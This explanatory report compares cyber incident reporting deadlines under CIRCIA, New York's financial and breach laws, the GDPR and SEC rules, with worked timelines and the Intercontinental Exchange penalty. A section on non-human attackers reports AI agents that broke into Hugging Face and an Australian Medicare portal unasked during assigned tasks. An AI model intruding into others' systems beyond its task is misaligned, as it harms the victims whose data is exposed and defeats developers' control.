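# Deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, and how they apply to attacks by AI systems

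## The three deadlines and the laws they come from

Cyber incident reporting deadlines are legal limits on how long an organisation may wait before telling someone outside it about a cyber incident. A cyber incident is an event that harms or endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. Examples include a leak of a retailer's customer list and a hospital booking system stopped by ransomware (intruders lock the files and demand money). A data breach is a cyber incident in which someone gains access to personal or confidential data without permission.

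Three deadlines recur in United States law. Organisations that run important services, or that hold a licence from a financial regulator, have 72 hours to tell the government about a serious incident. If they pay a ransom, they have 24 hours to report the payment. In New York and some other states, businesses of almost any kind have 30 days to send a victim notice, which tells people that someone has accessed their personal data.

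The three deadlines come from a federal statute, a state regulator's rule and a set of state consumer laws, which date from different years and cover only partly overlapping groups of organisations. Two New York laws contain all three numbers, which may cause some of the confusion, but the 30 days in those laws are for explaining a ransom payment to the state, not for notifying victims.

### Who receives the report

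A government cyber agency collects reports mainly to warn other potential targets. The US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), released a more detailed reporting form in November 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, quotes its acting head of cybersecurity, Chris Butera, on the reasoning: "one organization's detection is another's protection". Even a report with little information can serve this purpose, since a single detail about how the intruders got in may be enough for another company to block the same method.

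A sector or market regulator supervises the organisation that is reporting. The New York State Department of Financial Services oversees more than 3,000 institutions with over $9.7 trillion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* (2024). The department can ask a company for more information about an incident and fine one that breaks its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, fined the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange $10 million in May 2024 for waiting five days to report a breach. Companies have reason to be more guarded with a regulator than with CISA. The federal act behind CISA's coming rule will prevent submitted reports from being used as evidence in enforcement actions, though the protection does not cover the underlying incident (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure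 Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026).

The affected people need information that helps them protect themselves, such as by changing a password or watching a bank account, more than they need the technical history of an intrusion. The current New York statute, in the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), therefore requires the notice to list the kinds of information involved, a contact at the business, and the government agencies that advise on identity theft. The business must also tell the state attorney general, the department of state and the state police how many people it is notifying and when, and send them a copy of the notice template. If it is notifying more than 5,000 New Yorkers at once, it must also notify the credit reporting agencies.

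### The main US laws, and which are in force

- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments, with both reports going to CISA. It is not yet in force. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications.
- New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies uses the same two numbers, with reports to the state's superintendent of financial services. It is in force. The present wording is in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), and companies had to follow its reporting section from December 2023.
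- New York's general breach law gives a business 30 days from discovery to notify residents. It is in force, and the 30-day limit applied from the day the governor signed it, 24 December 2024, as the National Law Review reported.
- A newer New York law puts towns, counties and public authorities under the 72-hour and 24-hour limits, with reports to the state's homeland security division. It too is in force, according to CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York.

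When people speak of "the 72-hour rule", they most often mean CIRCIA, which does not yet bind any private company. Under the statute's text in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, its reporting duties begin only on dates that CISA's final rule will set. CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 for that rule, and Poireault records that it also missed a target of May 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reported that it was still pending on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, while everyone else could do so voluntarily.

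The 72-hour deadline is spreading. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes coming federal rules that will give government contractors 72 hours to report breaches of sensitive but unclassified information. The 30-day deadline is much less uniform. All states require some notice to residents, but as of late 2024 some allowed 60 days and others, including California, set no specific number of days.

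Suppose that on a Monday morning a New York bank determines that ransomware has spread through a material part of its systems, and discovers that the intruders have copied customer records. It must notify the superintendent by Thursday morning and its customers within 30 days of that Monday. If it pays the ransom at noon on Tuesday of the following week, it must report the payment by noon on Wednesday. Within 30 days of the payment, it must also explain to the superintendent in writing why it had to pay and what alternatives it considered. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a bank within its scope will have to report to CISA too, unless one form can somehow satisfy both the federal and state duties. The statute contemplates this only for reports that go to another federal agency.

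### Twenty-four hours from what?

In the American laws, the trigger for the 24-hour deadline, meaning the event or state of knowledge that starts a deadline running, is an extortion payment rather than a demand. CIRCIA gives a covered entity (an organisation to which the law applies) 24 hours after it has paid, and New York's financial rule likewise counts from what it calls an extortion payment. The common shorthand that an ordinary breach gets 72 hours and one involving extortion gets 24 is therefore wrong for these laws. If the bank in the example had received its ransom note on the Monday and refused to pay, it would never have faced a 24-hour deadline.

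CIRCIA's definition of a ransomware attack, which the National Law Review quotes, covers even a threat to use malicious code if the aim is to extort money. But that definition identifies which payments a victim must report. For the separate 72-hour duty, the statute requires CISA to exclude a bare threat of disruption, though the duty applies if a real incident follows the threat. In New York, ransomware that gets into a material part of a company's systems must be reported within 72 hours, whether or not anyone pays.

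Switzerland comes closest to setting a 24-hour deadline for every breach linked to extortion. Since 1 April 2025, its operators of critical infrastructure, including cantonal and communal administrations, have had 24 hours from discovering an attack to report it to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NCSC's *Obligation to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure comes into force* lists attacks that involve "blackmail, threats or coercion" among those that qualify. The same deadline applies to attacks that leak information or endanger a service without any demand, and the duty covers only critical infrastructure. Operators who fail to report may face a fine, according to NCSC's *Reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure mandatory from 1 April 2025*. The European Union's NIS2 directive, its 2022 law on the cybersecurity of essential and important services, also requires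 an early warning within 24 hours for significant incidents of any kind.

Bills have tried several other combinations:

- A US Senate bill of July 2021 would have given federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure operators 24 hours from "confirmation" of an incident, as Hunton's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill on Reporting Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incidents* notes. Extortion would have made no difference. Congress went the other way in CIRCIA, which forbids CISA to demand an incident report any sooner than 72 hours.
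- The Ransom Disclosure Act, a proposal by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deborah Ross, allowed 48 hours, running from payment, according to ITPro's *Senator to introduce new bill to force ransomware payment disclosures*.
- A 2026 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have local public bodies report a ransomware incident within 48 hours, paid or not.
- A British bill of 2025 does start from the extortion itself. As Westminster Brief sets it out, companies with a turnover above £25 million, and those responsible for critical national infrastructure, would have to tell the government after falling victim to cyber-extortion or ransomware. It gives them 72 hours.

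We found no enacted law or pending bill that sets a 24-hour deadline for extortion-linked breaches in general. One may still exist, since legislatures are considering many cyber bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes one of these bills, a Senate proposal to limit liability and state enforcement.

### How the deadlines accumulated

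The duty to notify individuals is the oldest of these duties. S&P Global starts its history of breach notification with California's Senate Bill 1386, which passed in 2002 and required businesses to tell Californians when an intruder had obtained their personal data. Every other state eventually passed a similar law. The early laws required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay," while later ones set numerical deadlines. New York's statute still contains that phrase, followed in the same sentence by the 30-day maximum.

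Laws of this kind protect people whose personal data has leaked. They don't cover an attack that shuts down a water plant without exposing anyone's records. A government that wants to know about such attacks needs a different rule, which requires reports to an authority whether or not personal data is involved.

The best-known step towards reporting to authorities was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Since 2018 it has given organisations that handle Europeans' personal data 72 hours, from becoming aware of a breach, to notify a data protection authority. It kept the focus on personal data but made a regulator the first to be told. Three months before the regulation applied, only 33 percent of companies in an Ernst & Young survey had a compliance plan, a figure that Sinha (2022) cites as a warning for the United States in *To strengthen American cybersecurity, we need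 clear incident reporting rules*. New York's financial rule, which also set a 72-hour deadline, took effect earlier, in March 2017, though the European regulation dates from 2016 and is often credited with the idea. The deadline was already in the older text of New York's rule, which the 2023 amendment shows in brackets.

Two attacks pushed the US government towards a general reporting law. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to get inside federal agencies and large businesses. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a main fuel supply line for the East Coast. Until then the government had relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the move to mandatory reports to concerns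 raised by the two attacks, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine made more urgent. President Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022.

The new law departed from the state model in two ways, as lawyers at the time pointed out in Ropes & Gray's *Expansive Federal Breach Reporting Requirement Becomes Law* (2022). It covered incidents with no personal data in them, and its deadlines were far shorter than the 30 to 45 days or more that states then typically allowed. Who should receive the reports was contested. The FBI had campaigned for changes to the bill that would have shifted responsibility from CISA to the bureau, and its director, Christopher Wray, wanted "one call to be a call to us all". Congress kept CISA as the recipient but obliged it to pass each report on to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. Sinha, who runs the security company Rubrik, had a different worry: companies might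 spend the first three days after an attack on paperwork when they should be containing it. (His company sells security products to those same businesses, so he is not a disinterested witness, but plenty of people outside the industry would recognise the problem.)

### Attackers that are not people

People carried out the attacks that prompted all these laws, but that can no longer be assumed of new attacks. In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the operation and use AI for some of the work, such as writing convincing emails or searching a program for flaws. In an AI-operated attack, an AI agent carries out most of the steps itself. An AI agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The difference is one of degree, and a single campaign may go from AI-assisted to AI-operated as the people involved hand over more of the work.

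An AI system can carry out an attack that nobody wanted. A developer may give its agent a task or a test, and the agent may break into a stranger's system along the way without being told to. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at an Australian Medicare portal. That September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported growing concern among US lawmakers, after recent cyber incidents, that developers were losing control of their most advanced models.

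An unintended intrusion by an AI agent can expose the same records as a deliberate one, but some of the reporting rules fit it badly. There is normally no ransom demand, so there is no payment to report within 24 hours. The agent's developer may have logs of everything the agent did, and may learn of the intrusion before the victim does. However, CIRCIA and the two main New York laws put their duties on the organisation that suffered the incident or holds the data. They don't require an outside developer to tell anyone merely because its agent got in.

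These laws rarely mention AI, and some cover attacks by AI systems more clearly than others. New York's financial rule defines a cybersecurity event as "any act or attempt, successful or unsuccessful" to gain unauthorised access to a system or to disrupt or misuse it. This definition doesn't depend on who or what the attacker is. The state's general breach law is less clear, because it requires notice to residents whose information "a person without valid authorization" has accessed or acquired, and an AI agent is not obviously a person. A court might well treat the company or individual running the agent as that person, which seems the sensible reading, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

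Rules written with human attackers in mind need to cover attacks that AI helps with or carries out, and to produce reports while a warning can still help. A law can cover an attack by an AI agent and still produce a report too late to be useful, particularly if the agent works faster than people can notice, understand and report the attack.

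## What starts the clock

A 72-hour deadline can give a company three days or several weeks to report an incident, depending on when the 72 hours begin. Under all the main laws, the clock starts when the victim believes, knows or decides something about the incident, rather than when the intruder gets in. Victims often learn of the intrusion only much later.

### Four triggers

CIRCIA, the US law for critical infrastructure, gives a company 72 hours from when it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed version of the rule, does not define the phrase but explains how the agency would read it. A company may first need to rule out a harmless cause or see how far the damage extends. CISA expects this analysis to take "hours, not days" in most cases, and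 to be done by technical experts, not executives. A company that is locked out of its systems and receives a ransom demand at the same moment has its reasonable belief immediately, without any analysis.

The phrase comes from the statute, so the final rule can't replace it, but CISA could still change how it interprets the phrase. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the White House review of the rule as a last opportunity for industry to comment.

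New York's financial rule gives a company 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident "after determining" that one has occurred. Determining that something happened means reaching a conclusion, which sounds more demanding than believing it. According to a checklist by the law firm Pillsbury, the determination typically involves legal guidance. The rule sets no time limit for making the determination.

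Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes "aware" of a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers an organisation aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The organisation may first carry out a short investigation, during which it does not count as aware. The 72 hours apply "where feasible", and an organisation that takes longer must give its reasons.

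Under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, the clock starts when a company listed on US stock markets decides that a cyber incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company then has four business days to disclose the incident publicly. It makes the materiality decision itself, but must do so "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC first proposed "as soon as practicable". It relaxed the wording so that companies wouldn't rush out disclosures based on too little information, according to Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023).

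### How serious the incident must be

The trigger sets when a deadline starts. A separate threshold determines whether an incident must be reported, and the laws express it in adjectives that seem interchangeable but differ in meaning.

- CIRCIA covers "substantial" incidents. Under CISA's proposal these include a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on the safety of operational systems, and a disruption of the company's ability to do business. If the intruder came in through a compromised supplier, any unauthorised access is enough.
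- NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers "significant" incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. (CIRCIA also uses "significant", but for a graver class of incident that CISA must review in detail.)
- New York's financial rule covers incidents with a reasonable likelihood of "materially harming" a material part of normal operations. It also covers ransomware in a material part of the company's systems, and any incident affecting the company that it must report to another government body. A duty to report to CISA could therefore create a duty to report to New York.
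- The SEC's test is also "material", but to investors. An attack could shut down one clinic's computers for a week without mattering much to the shareholders of a large hospital chain.
- The GDPR starts from the opposite presumption. Organisations must report every personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that temporarily loses access to critical patient data, which could put lives at risk, with a media company that can't send its newsletter for several hours.

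The laws also differ on when a company has to assess how serious the incident is. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours start once the company knows that someone has compromised personal data, and it has to work out the risk to individuals within that time. Under CIRCIA, New York's rule and the SEC's, the assessment comes first, because the deadline starts only when the company believes, determines or decides that the incident meets the threshold. A long internal argument about severity therefore uses up time under the GDPR, but under the SEC's rule it postpones the start of the deadline until the delay becomes unreasonable.

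### Suspected and confirmed breaches

None of the four laws uses confirmation of a breach as its trigger, though some come close. Companies often speak of a "confirmed breach", which ordinarily means there is proof, such as a log of files leaving the network. A breach is suspected when there are only signs of one, such as a login at a strange hour.

CIRCIA's trigger, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, is the furthest from confirmation. Several commenters told CISA that a company has this belief only when it has confirmed or definitively established the incident. CISA disagreed, calling reasonable belief "a much lower threshold" and adding that Congress would have written "confirmation" if it had meant that. CISA seems right, since the 2021 Senate bill did use that word.

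Awareness under the GDPR is closer to confirmation, but an organisation only needs to be reasonably certain that a breach happened. It doesn't need to know how large the breach was or who was behind it. The EDPB gives the example of an employee losing a USB stick with unencrypted personal data. The organisation may never find out whether anyone read the files, but it has lost control of them, so it is aware once it realises the stick is missing. If a criminal claims to have stolen an organisation's data, the organisation may check its systems before it counts as aware, which is sensible because extortionists can fake their proof.

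An organisation can't avoid becoming aware by leaving an alert unread. The EDPB expects it to start investigating as soon as possible, and warns that failing to act in time could itself count as a failure to notify if a breach did occur. The maximum fine for that is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. The guidelines don't say how many hours a "short" investigation may last, but they say it should take longer than "soon after the initial alert" only in exceptional cases. During the public consultation, Tavares's *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* called "aware" a bit vague and asked whether a company would need evidence of when it became aware, or whether one line in its report would do. The final version doesn't settle either point. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB’s Final Guidelines* concludes from a companion set of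 guidelines that companies probably can't delay notification by extending the investigation, because they don't have to finish assessing the risk before they notify.

The SEC's rule also gives companies no discretion to delay a report because an investigation is still running, as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* notes. If intruders have taken a company's most valuable information, the company may know enough to call the incident material long before it knows everything they took. In a May 2024 statement summarised in JD Supra's *Living in a Material World*, an SEC director similarly said that whether an incident is material and what its impact will be are separate questions, and that a company can sometimes answer the first while still working on the second.

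### One intrusion, four due dates

A hypothetical hospital company has shares on the New York Stock Exchange. It runs hospitals in New York, a clinic in Dublin, and a health insurer with a New York licence, all on one network. We assume that CIRCIA's rule is in force as CISA proposed it and covers the company. All times are New York time.

- Monday 1 March 2027, 09:00: an analyst sees an administrator's account log in from a country where the company has no staff.
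- Tuesday 2 March, 14:00: the security team finds malware running on the server that holds patient records. The server has been sending large amounts of data to an unknown address.
- Friday 5 March, 11:00: the team recovers logs which prove that the intruders copied patient and insurance records, including some from Dublin. At 15:00 the insurer concludes, with its lawyers, that it has had a reportable incident under New York's rule.
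- Wednesday 10 March, 16:00: executives decide that the incident is material to investors.

| Law | What starts the deadline | Start | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief in a substantial incident | Tuesday 2 March, 14:00 | Friday 5 March, 14:00 |
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | Friday 5 March, 11:00 | Monday 8 March, 11:00 |
| New York financial rule | Determination that an incident occurred | Friday 5 March, 15:00 | Monday 8 March, 15:00 |
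| SEC | Decision that the incident is material | Wednesday 10 March | Tuesday 16 March |

(The GDPR time is a plain count of 72 hours. A separate EU regulation on calculating time limits may allow slightly longer.)

Monday's login starts none of these deadlines, although the company ought to look into it. Tuesday is harder to judge, but the malware was running on the server with the patient records, and data was going out. That should be enough for a reasonable belief, even though nobody has yet proved a theft. Going by CISA's examples, as summarized by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the incident would probably not be substantial if antivirus software had quarantined the malware before it could run, or if the only effect had been a brief outage of one business system.

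The report to CISA is therefore due three hours after the proof arrives on Friday. A company that started counting only when the proof arrived would file on Monday, almost three days late.

The other dates in the table are less certain than they look. A data protection authority might argue that the company was already aware on Tuesday, which would bring the GDPR deadline forward to Friday afternoon. New York's superintendent might ask why the insurer needed until Friday to make its determination. The SEC filing is on time if the count starts on 10 March, but the company knew on 5 March that it had lost patient records. If the executives had met that afternoon and reached the same decision, the filing would have been due on Thursday 11 March.

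The company would owe other notices too. If it discovered the breach on 5 March, New York's 30-day deadline for telling patients would fall on Sunday 4 April. American hospitals also have duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Paubox, which sells email security to health care providers, advises them in *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) to plan for CISA's deadline alongside HIPAA's.

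### Four days at the stock exchange's parent

The $10 million penalty against Intercontinental Exchange, the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange, gives some idea of how much deliberation a regulator will tolerate. The case arose under Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges and other key parts of the securities markets and is stricter than the four-business-day rule. Covered firms must tell the SEC "immediately" once they have a reasonable basis to conclude that someone has got into their systems, and send a written notice within 24 hours. They can instead include an intrusion with little or no impact (a "de minimis" event) in a quarterly report, but they have to decide straight away that it qualifies.

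According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024), another company warned Intercontinental on Thursday 15 April 2021 that attackers might have compromised one of its VPN devices, which let staff connect to the corporate network remotely. Intercontinental's security team gave the matter the lowest of five severity ratings. On Friday morning the team tested all the VPN devices and found one suspicious. That afternoon it confirmed that the device contained malicious code, and it raised the rating to the middle level. Over the following days it took the device offline, examined it, hired an outside security firm and worked with the manufacturer. By Tuesday 20 April it had found no sign that the intruders had got any further. It did not tell the legal and compliance staff of the subsidiaries that had to report until then, and they classed the intrusion as de minimis.

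The SEC did not dispute that classification, and its order does not criticize the technical response, most of which looks like good practice. The violation was that the subsidiaries had a reasonable basis to conclude on Friday that there had been an intrusion, but spent four days finding out whether it mattered before anyone considered telling the regulator. (Some accounts give the figure as five days, counted from the first warning.) According to the SEC's announcement (2024), its staff had contacted the companies first, while looking into reports of similar weaknesses elsewhere. In it, the enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that in cybersecurity "four days can be an eternity". The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

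Part of the failure was a flaw in the company's procedures. Under the incident plan, staff had to treat any intrusion as potentially reportable at once, but automatic emails went to the subsidiaries' compliance staff only for incidents in the top two severity levels. This intrusion was given a middle rating, so the people who knew about the reporting duty didn't hear of it.

The penalty was large for an intrusion that did so little damage. Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting* calls it apparently the second highest that the SEC had imposed over a cyber incident. The SEC said the amount reflected earlier violations of its rules by several of the subsidiaries. The case shows that a regulator may treat time spent assessing the damage as delay, even if the assessment turns out to be correct. It doesn't mean that a hospital company or an ordinary listed business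 can't deliberate for four days, since the rules for those companies don't say "immediately".

### When a supplier finds the breach

Many companies keep their data on someone else's computers, so a supplier is often the first to notice a breach. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer "without undue delay" once it becomes aware of a breach. The supplier doesn't have to assess the risk first. The EDPB considers that, in principle, the customer becomes aware when the supplier informs it, which starts the customer's 72 hours. A supplier with hundreds of affected customers has to inform each of them, and each customer then has its own deadline.

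The GDPR doesn't set a number of hours within which the supplier must notify the hospital. Suppose that the hospital company's billing supplier discovers a theft of patient records on 1 March but doesn't tell the hospital until 10:00 on 15 March. The hospital then has until 10:00 on 18 March to notify the authority, so the authority could learn of the theft 17 days after the supplier did, even though the hospital met its deadline. The supplier may well have broken its own duty to notify the hospital. The EDPB recommends that suppliers notify promptly and send details later, and that contracts specify this. Bloomberg Law likewise advises companies in New York to check their contracts for notification duties, which may have other deadlines.

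American rules also cover incidents on suppliers' systems. Since the 2023 amendment, New York's 72-hour deadline has also run from when a company determines that an incident has occurred at an affiliate or an outside service provider. The SEC declined to exempt incidents on third-party systems, but companies have to disclose only the information available to them and needn't make inquiries outside their regular channels with the supplier, as Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains. So a supplier that shares little information can delay its customer's decision on whether an incident is material.

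The quality of an outsider's warning affects when the clock starts. If a stranger sends an organisation one of its customers' data and explains how they got it, the EDPB has no doubt that the organisation is aware. Intercontinental was warned only that a device might be compromised, and the SEC counted from the next day, when the company confirmed the compromise.

### Early reports against informed ones

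If the trigger is early, many first reports will contain little information, and some will be wrong. CISA accepts this and proposes to let companies answer many questions with "unknown at this time", provided they do so in good faith. When they learn more, they would have to promptly send a supplemental report that corrects or completes the first one. A company could also use a supplemental report to say that it has since concluded its incident was not substantial. The GDPR similarly allows approximate numbers and notification in phases.

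The case against early triggers is that they take people away from the response to write about something they don't yet understand, and that false alarms take up the agency's time. The companies that asked CISA to wait for confirmation had a reasonable worry, and supplemental reports don't fully address it, because they take work too.

Late triggers should produce fuller reports, but they let the company influence its own deadline. If the four business days run from a decision, whoever schedules the meeting to make that decision has some control over the due date. Some companies have disclosed incidents voluntarily, under a different item of the SEC's form, before deciding whether they were material. Gerding (2024), the SEC director whose statement appears above, noted that these companies must still make the decision without unreasonable delay. If they decide that an incident was material,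 they must make the mandatory filing within four business days. But the SEC can judge whether a delay was unreasonable only afterwards, and only if it finds out what the company knew and when.

When the clock should start depends largely on who reads the report. A mistaken report to CISA is fairly easy to correct, since the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. A mistaken public filing can move a share price, and a correction doesn't repay the people who sold. It therefore seems reasonable for CIRCIA's clock to start early and the SEC's to start late, though the SEC's rule would be stronger if it also set an outer limit counted from discovery.

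### Attacks that nobody notices

Every trigger described so far depends on what the victim knows. If intruders copy a database and nobody notices, no deadline starts, and the company has broken no reporting rule. CISA's proposed form would include the date of the earliest unauthorised activity, so a report filed after a late discovery would at least show how long the intruders had been inside.

Lawmakers have tried to limit this problem with separate duties to monitor for breaches. The GDPR requires organisations to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, and the EDPB treats the ability to detect one as an essential part of security. The New York State Department of Financial Services requires companies to monitor what authorised users do. Large companies must also run software that looks for anomalous activity, including intruders moving between machines,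 and collect their security logs in one place, unless their security chief approves an equivalent in writing. A large company is one with at least $20 million in annual revenue, counting all of its own business but only the New York business of its affiliates. Together with all its affiliates, it must also have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Many small firms, which are the least likely to detect an intruder, are exempt from the monitoring duties but must still report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

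Monitoring makes detection more likely, but a company can meet all these requirements and still miss a careful intruder. It may then have to hear about the intrusion from someone else, which can take months. The Australian government, for example, learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal in June.

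## The 72-hour report to government

CIRCIA will cover more of the American economy than any earlier federal reporting law, but it does not require anyone to report yet. The U.S. Code defines a reportable incident by reference to CISA's final rule, so there is no legal definition of what to report until CISA publishes that rule. The final text is with the White House and is not public. The best guide to it is the version CISA proposed in April 2024. The details below come from that version and could still change.

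### Where the rule stands

In July 2026, after CISA had missed two earlier dates, the government set a new target of September, according to Poireault. SC Media attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. CISA also had to deal with many objections from commenters, who asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer match with other federal reporting rules, as Mascellino notes. Nobody outside the government knows how far CISA met these requests.

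White House reviewers have often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. They received this one on 1 October, but its publication doesn't seem to have been announced by early December. A federal rule this expensive normally can't take effect until at least 60 days after publication, so companies probably won't have to comply before February 2027.

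### Who would have to report

An organisation would first have to belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The list includes energy, water and banking, but also food and "commercial facilities" such as hotels and casinos. It would then have to be either larger than the federal limit for a small business in its industry, or one of the kinds of organisation that CISA wants to hear from whatever their size. Among these are:

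- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and the small rural hospitals that the government classes as "critical access";
- water systems that serve more than 3,300 people;
- state and local governments with a population of at least 50,000;
- school districts with at least 1,000 students;
- banks under federal regulation and federally insured credit unions;
- defence contractors that must already report incidents to the Pentagon. There are about 72,000 of these, which makes them the largest such group, according to Poireault.

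A national hotel chain would therefore have to report because it is big, and a water company with six employees would have to report because it supplies water. A small software firm might meet neither test, although separate criteria apply to technology companies.

CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations. Many commenters warned that covering so many would bring in too many reports and hide the important ones. CISA replied that it could manage large volumes with better technology, and that it worried more about receiving too few. Its argument is strongest for attacks that spread through a shared supplier. Each victim may see only a minor intrusion, and nobody can tell that there are hundreds of victims until the reports reach one place. The argument is weaker for a large company whose computers have little connection to anyone else's, but it would be hard to write a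 rule that identified such companies in advance.

CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the federal government. It expected 210,525 reports, including supplemental ones, or roughly $12,000 per report. Industry's share averages about $4,400 per organisation. The largest part of that is for reading the rule and working out what it requires, followed by keeping records and then writing the reports. CISA describes benefits such as earlier warnings but doesn't put a dollar value on them, so its figures can't show whether the rule is worth the money. The figures date from early 2024, and a rise in successful attacks since then would mean more reports.

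### Which incidents count

The proposed definition of a "substantial" incident depends mainly on harm to the victim's systems or operations. CISA's examples make the threshold clearer. An attack would probably qualify if it encrypted a core business system, disrupted 911 calls, or made a chemical plant significantly more likely to release something hazardous. The theft of one employee's password probably wouldn't qualify if a second login check stopped the thief from using it.

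CIRCIA covers only incidents that actually jeopardise a system or its data, so blocked phishing emails, failed logins and near misses don't count. The system doesn't have to be an important one, though. Some commenters wanted to limit reports to attacks on critical systems, but CISA declined, partly so that companies wouldn't have to decide beforehand which of their systems were critical. Even brief access can be enough if the intruder reaches the right machine, such as the server that controls who may log in across a whole network.

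A company may not know within three days whether an outage came from an intruder or a software bug. CISA would still require a report if the damage was serious enough and the company reasonably believed that someone might have caused the outage without lawful authority. The company would not have to report an outage if it knew for certain that the cause was innocent.

The proposal excludes lawful government activity, such as a police search under a warrant. It also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner asked. If a hospital hires security testers and they accidentally crash its booking system, the hospital doesn't have to report the crash. The owner must give permission first, so the exclusion doesn't cover an uninvited hacker who later describes the intrusion as a test.

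### What the first report contains

Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, with the rule in force as CISA proposed it, a water utility serving 20,000 people discovers that an intruder has changed the settings on its pumps. It has a reasonable belief straight away, so its report is due by 10:00 on Thursday. The report would have to include, as far as the utility knew them:

- which systems the attack affected, what they do and where they are;
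- when the attack began, when the utility detected it, and how long the intruder had access;
- the effect on the water supply, and on public health and safety;
- the kinds of information the intruder saw or took;
- the flaw that let the intruder in, with the name and version of the product;
- the intruder's methods, and technical traces such as network addresses and samples of malicious software;
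- the security measures in place at the time, including whatever caught the attack;
- anything that identifies whoever was responsible;
- what the utility had done in response, and who was helping.

Few utilities could answer all of this by Thursday. The product version and the technical traces matter most to other potential victims, because another utility can use them that same day to check its own pumps for the flaw. Information about the utility's defences is less urgent, but over time CISA could use it to learn which measures work.

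The utility would fill the gaps in supplemental reports. The proposed regulation sets no deadline in hours for these, except after a ransom payment. The utility isn't required to tell CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved, but its duty to send supplemental reports continues until it does.

### Reports to other agencies, and records

The proposal would excuse a company from reporting an incident to CISA if it reports substantially the same information to another federal agency, early enough for that agency to pass it on by CISA's deadline. The exception applies only if the two agencies have signed an agreement and CISA has published it. CISA can end an agreement at any time, and the company is responsible for checking that one covers its case.

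The exception will be of little use if there are few agreements. CISA said it would try to have them ready before the rule took effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A company can't rely on the exception until the agreements are in place. Federal agencies have a separate exemption because another law already requires them to report to CISA.

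The proposal would require a company to preserve data about the incident for at least two years after its most recent required report, whether it uses the exception or reports to CISA directly. The data include system logs, copies of malicious software, images of affected machines, any messages exchanged with the attacker, and reports by outside investigators. The duty starts when the company first reasonably believes that it has had a reportable incident or when it pays a ransom, whichever comes first. The company doesn't have to create records it never had, such as logs it didn't keep before the attack. Keeping the data for two years helps investigators, who sometimes connect two attacks only long after both are over.

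### Who sees the report

CISA has up to 24 hours to pass a report on to other agencies, so the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for water, might not see the utility's report until Friday morning, four days after the discovery. A federal agency that receives an incident report from a company must likewise give it to CISA within 24 hours. The U.S. Code requires the agencies' sharing agreements to be fast enough to meet CIRCIA's overall timeline.

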